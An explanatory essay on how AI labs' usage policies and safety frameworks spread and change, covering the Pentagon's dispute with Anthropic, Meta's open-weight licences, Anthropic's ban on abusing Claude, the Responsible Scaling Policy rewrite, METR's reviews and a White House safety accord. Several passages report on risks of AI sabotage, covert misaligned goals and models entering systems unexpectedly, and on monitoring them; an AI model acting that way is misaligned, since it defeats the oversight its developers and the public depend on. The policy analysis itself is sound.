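The courts have not settled how far a customer may go in pressing its terms. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public. The government had also told military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's labelling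 of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court found "ample support" for the decision, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was weighing its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the ruling as a victory for the Pentagon and President Trump.

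On military use, the labs mostly adapted their policies to the customer. OpenAI abandoned its early ban, and Meta made exceptions to a similar one. OpenAI also repeated Anthropic's stricter limits in public while accepting a contract that tied them to the government's rules. Changing views of foreign threats may also have contributed, as OpenAI says they did in its case. Buyers had imposed supplier codes on factories that wanted their orders, but here a large buyer used the same power to loosen a supplier's rules.

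### Rules for models that anyone can download

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up the means of enforcement described above. Once someone has downloaded Llama, they can run it on their own computers, where Meta cannot see their requests or close their account. Meta asks people to report violations by email. It could sue for breach of the licence, but would first have to find out who was breaking it and where.

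Meta's policy banned military use of Llama, but Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted the model for military purposes. Three days later, Meta announced an exception to the ban for American agencies. The timing made the exception look like a response to the report, although Meta could hardly have prepared it in three days.

The Llama 4 policy also forbids users to remove safety measures, but those who do so anyway are just as unlikely to be caught. Such a rule probably affects large companies most, since they have lawyers and a reputation to protect. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and researchers to ask for an exception if the policy rules out their project.

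Licences still spread a policy's wording effectively. *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a Portuguese-language model built on Llama 2, replaces Meta's product name with Bode's and keeps the rest. It states that it follows Meta's policy and directs readers to Meta's website for the latest copy. None of the four large labs' policies gives another lab such explicit credit. Meta also reused its opening formula about "safe and fair use" in its September 2026 rules for developers who work with its smart glasses (Meta 2026).

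Other developers set no such rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't limit how people use the product. A customer who dislikes a lab's usage policy can switch to such a model if it is good enough for the job.

Meta regains some control when it hosts a model itself. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, customers of Meta's 2026 API must accept a separate usage policy and let Meta keep their content to detect violations. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same tools.

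### Anthropic's ban on abusing its models

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is in the same section as its bans on bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. Anthropic announced the change on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), alongside new controls for AI that operates machinery. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain allowed.

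Anthropic already had a way to enforce the rule. In August 2025 it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations, but only after repeated refusals and attempts to change the subject had failed. Claude will not do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Goa (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

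The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15 to 20%, and the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. The model's figure is weak evidence, because a language model's statements about itself depend on its training. But if abuse has no purpose, banning it takes little away from users, so even a small chance of preventing harm could justify the rule.

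Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, rejects the idea that AI systems are conscious or can suffer, and he thinks acting on that idea is "very dangerous", according to *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. This objection applies more to how a lab trains its models than to how it treats abusive customers, since a lab could enforce the rule without mentioning welfare to the model. But a lab that adopted the rule would still seem to concede that AI systems might be conscious or able to suffer, and Suleyman rejects that.

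Anthropic has passed OpenAI in revenue, so its ban tests whether a lab that is gaining on its rivals can set a norm. No other lab has visibly adopted a similar ban so far. OpenAI did not include one in the revised policy it announced on 21 October, 13 days after Anthropic's, although it may have written most of the text before Anthropic's announcement. Google has not changed its policy since 2024.

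The rule had been in force for only three weeks by early December, and rivals have sometimes taken far longer to copy a conduct norm, as when Mozilla launched a bug bounty nine years after Netscape did. No customer as large as the Pentagon is pressing the labs to adopt or reject this rule. The tool behind it may spread more easily than the rule itself, because a rival could let its chatbot end abusive conversations just to save computing power.

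## Who controls AI safety frameworks now that others have copied them?

Each AI lab writes and revises its own safety framework, so no company or standards body controls the practice as a whole. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published similar documents, and California, New York and the EU have drawn on them for new rules.

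Unlike Netscape and IBM, Anthropic did not lead its market when it started the practice of publishing AI safety frameworks, and it has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Its experience shows how much control an originator has while it is strong, but not how much it would keep after losing market share.

### How the first policy worked

Anthropic built the policy on conditional promises. If a model could do a certain dangerous thing, the company would put certain safeguards in place before going further. The process had four steps:

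1. Set a capability threshold. One example was a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon.
2. Test for it. Anthropic originally promised to run its tests at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests had to give warning early, with a margin equal to a further sixfold growth in effective compute.
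3. Require safeguards. A model that reached the threshold needed a package called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. Delay if the safeguards are missing. Anthropic would hold back the model and, if necessary, stop training until they were ready.

These promises had force because Anthropic made them before it knew which models they would delay. The tests turned out to be the hardest part. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. When in doubt, Anthropic applied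 the stricter safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The company has also broken its own rules in small ways. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

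A later lapse was more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models that required them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026. A framework can therefore be officially in force for almost a year while one of its main safeguards is partly switched off.

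### What the twelve frameworks share

METR, the evaluation group whose testers worked on GPT-4, also claims credit for the idea, saying in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy followed that September. METR's predecessor, which Anthropic had thanked for its help, published its own description of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy came out. The two organisations had evidently worked on the idea together, so it is safer to describe Anthropic as the first to publish than as the inventor.

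METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It looked for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
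| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six companies had all nine elements METR checked for: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. Every company adopted the general elements, but fewer adopted the thresholds and the promises to stop, which distinguished Anthropic's policy from an ordinary security plan. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strict it was.

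Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research. The closest copies are also similar in detail. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's concerns "novice" users with a basic relevant technical background, and one of Microsoft's concerns people with some scientific or technical education. Other companies adopted the same type of document but changed its subject. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are closer to the subjects of a usage policy.

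Anthropic's name for the practice, "Responsible Scaling Policy", did not spread. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and METR uses "frontier AI safety policies" for all of them. Specialists still credit Anthropic with publishing the first one.

### Did Anthropic cause the others to follow?

Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged others, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Governments were also pressing the labs throughout this period:

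| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make safety promises to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | Leading labs publish accounts of their safety practices at the British government's request, days before its AI summit, and OpenAI announces that it is writing a framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version |
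| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish theirs around the time of the next summit, in Paris, which was the deadline |

The dates fit either explanation, since OpenAI's announcement came five weeks after Anthropic's policy but also in the week before the British summit. The frameworks' contents are better evidence. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to test new models for dangers such as biological and cyber risks, but did not say in advance which result would stop a release. OpenAI's trial framework did set such a limit, barring the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI probably took the idea of tying release decisions to test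 results from Anthropic or METR, whose influences are hard to separate because they had worked together.

The Seoul promise better explains the later frameworks. Companies that had shown little interest for 16 months published theirs within days of one another when the deadline arrived. But the promise used the same mechanism of thresholds and safeguards, so Anthropic and METR had some influence even on companies that were responding to a government.

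Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, but only twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR. IBM, Samsung and the French lab Mistral were among those that had not, and nobody could penalise them for it.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The most important change was to the fourth step, the delay. The company had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, and version 3.0 removed that language.

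Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models were beyond any single company. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which grades protection of model weights from 1 to 5. RAND considers the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models crossed a threshold, but political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness, and its own uncertain test results made a weak case for action.

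Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a halt, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The two researchers work at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and their analysis is the main source for the following comparison:

| Subject | Old policy (version 2.2) | Version 3.0 |
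|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Implied promise to pause | Promise to delay only in two specific situations |
| Planning ahead | Required safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protection of weights against hostile states | A future commitment by the company | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automation of AI research | Lower threshold: a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold: AI squeezes two years of progress into one |
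| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, plus sabotage by the AI itself |
| Regular reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Goals | None of this kind | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The changes left existing safeguards in place but weakened promises about the future. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other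 cases but does not commit to it.

A Risk Report goes further than a system card because it covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and gives an overall verdict. It must say whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The section on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. The section also includes Claude's own review of the argument.

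Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the roadmap's goals but does not guarantee that it will meet them. The goals include ambitious security research and central records of all important AI development that AI can search for suspicious behaviour. By April 2026 the company had reported meeting two goals. One was to launch the security research projects, which did not require the projects to succeed.

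### Objections to the rewrite

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more positive as they studied the text. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that might have moved governments, and a report disclosing high risk will not get the same attention. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

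Some of Anthropic's supporters felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his personal views. He says the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund agree that an escape clause existed, but say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. Karnofsky is right about the text, but his response is weaker on trust, since the company benefited from people believing it had made a firmer promise than it had.

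Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise unless a company may redefine its thresholds over time.

Anthropic has redefined one of its thresholds several times. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework abolished that threshold. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had disclosed the difficulty voluntarily and published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

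The current threshold is much higher. A model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to contribute to a doubling of the pace of progress. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Since July 2026, the threshold has explicitly excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

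GovAI's researchers also objected that Anthropic would largely be reviewing its own work. The company answered that few organisations were qualified to review it. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could help create some, for instance by committing to hire them. The July 2026 version requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for one.

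Anthropic's board approves changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, without needing any other company's consent. By contrast, after Netscape handed SSL over to the IETF, it had to win arguments there to change the protocol, and it soon stopped trying. Anthropic still controls its own policy, but not the policies that others based on it.

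### Did rivals loosen their frameworks too?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding reports or roadmaps. In fact the largest labs had already given themselves room to do so, and Anthropic had been the first:

| Date | Framework | When the company may relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
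| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | If a competitor reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Its use of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI said that before using its clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's second version had promised to press the US government for regulation in such a case. The rivals' clauses appeared within six months of Anthropic's broader one. Copying might explain the timing, but all three companies also faced the same competition and the same question from lawyers about what to do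 if nobody else kept the rules.

These clauses make it difficult to detect a reaction to version 3.0, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind could follow Anthropic in lowering their standards without changing the text of their frameworks. When frameworks depend on what competitors do, each company may also relax because another has, and the weakest participant then sets the standard for everyone.

One clause in Version 3.0 could instead lead Anthropic to follow its competitors. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay. A competitor has influenced Anthropic at least once. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had separate thresholds for misalignment. Anthropic had covered sabotage by AI under its threshold for AI research, but made it a separate category five months after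 DeepMind's framework.

In March 2026 Williams and Freund could find no other leading company that used anything as structured as a Risk Report to explain its decisions to proceed. They hoped others would copy it. Those companies now have less choice, because by law officials in California and the EU receive reports with much of the same content.

Anthropic started with only a narrow lead over the other labs in safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices in general, including their frameworks. In the July 2025 edition, seven months before the rewrite, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

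### From promise to legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, and within 30 days of making a material change, the company must publish its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

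Before 2026, a company that ignored its own AI safety framework risked only embarrassment. California now requires companies to follow the frameworks they write and can fine those that don't. This makes the practice more likely to last even if a company loses interest in it, but it also gives every company a reason to promise less.

Several labs keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own safety policy. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures and not expand it to meet every obligation.

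The definitions also differ. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's law sets a far lower bar: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic removed these from its main policy in version 3.0 but still has to address them in its compliance document. Legislators have kept parts of the practice that Anthropic dropped, although they did not make the pause a general rule.

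Anthropic still tries to influence the law. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill written by the company (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He thought the bill was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This complicates Williams and Freund's objection that a company that blames its retreat on a lack of regulation should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has been pushing, but for a law that might remove some of the duties its own framework inspired.

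### Outside reviewers and the White House accord

METR, which helped start the practice, has become its best-known outside critic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the first Risk Report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently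 ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case that the risk is low will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic keeps all its promises.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but made no redactions. A review published in November relied on much more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

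Greater access came with limits on what METR could publish. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's and lets the team report its conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

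Outside review has since become a shared promise. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

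| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Meet basic internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the listed steps ties a safeguard to a capability threshold or requires a company to delay a model. The accord adopts the oversight part of the safety frameworks but omits these requirements, which made Anthropic's original policy unusual.

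The accord goes further than Anthropic's July policy in one respect, by calling for an outside auditor whether or not a model is highly capable. Anthropic had announced stronger outside assessment in the same month, so it again shares the credit. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, are not among the six signatories. The signatories did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
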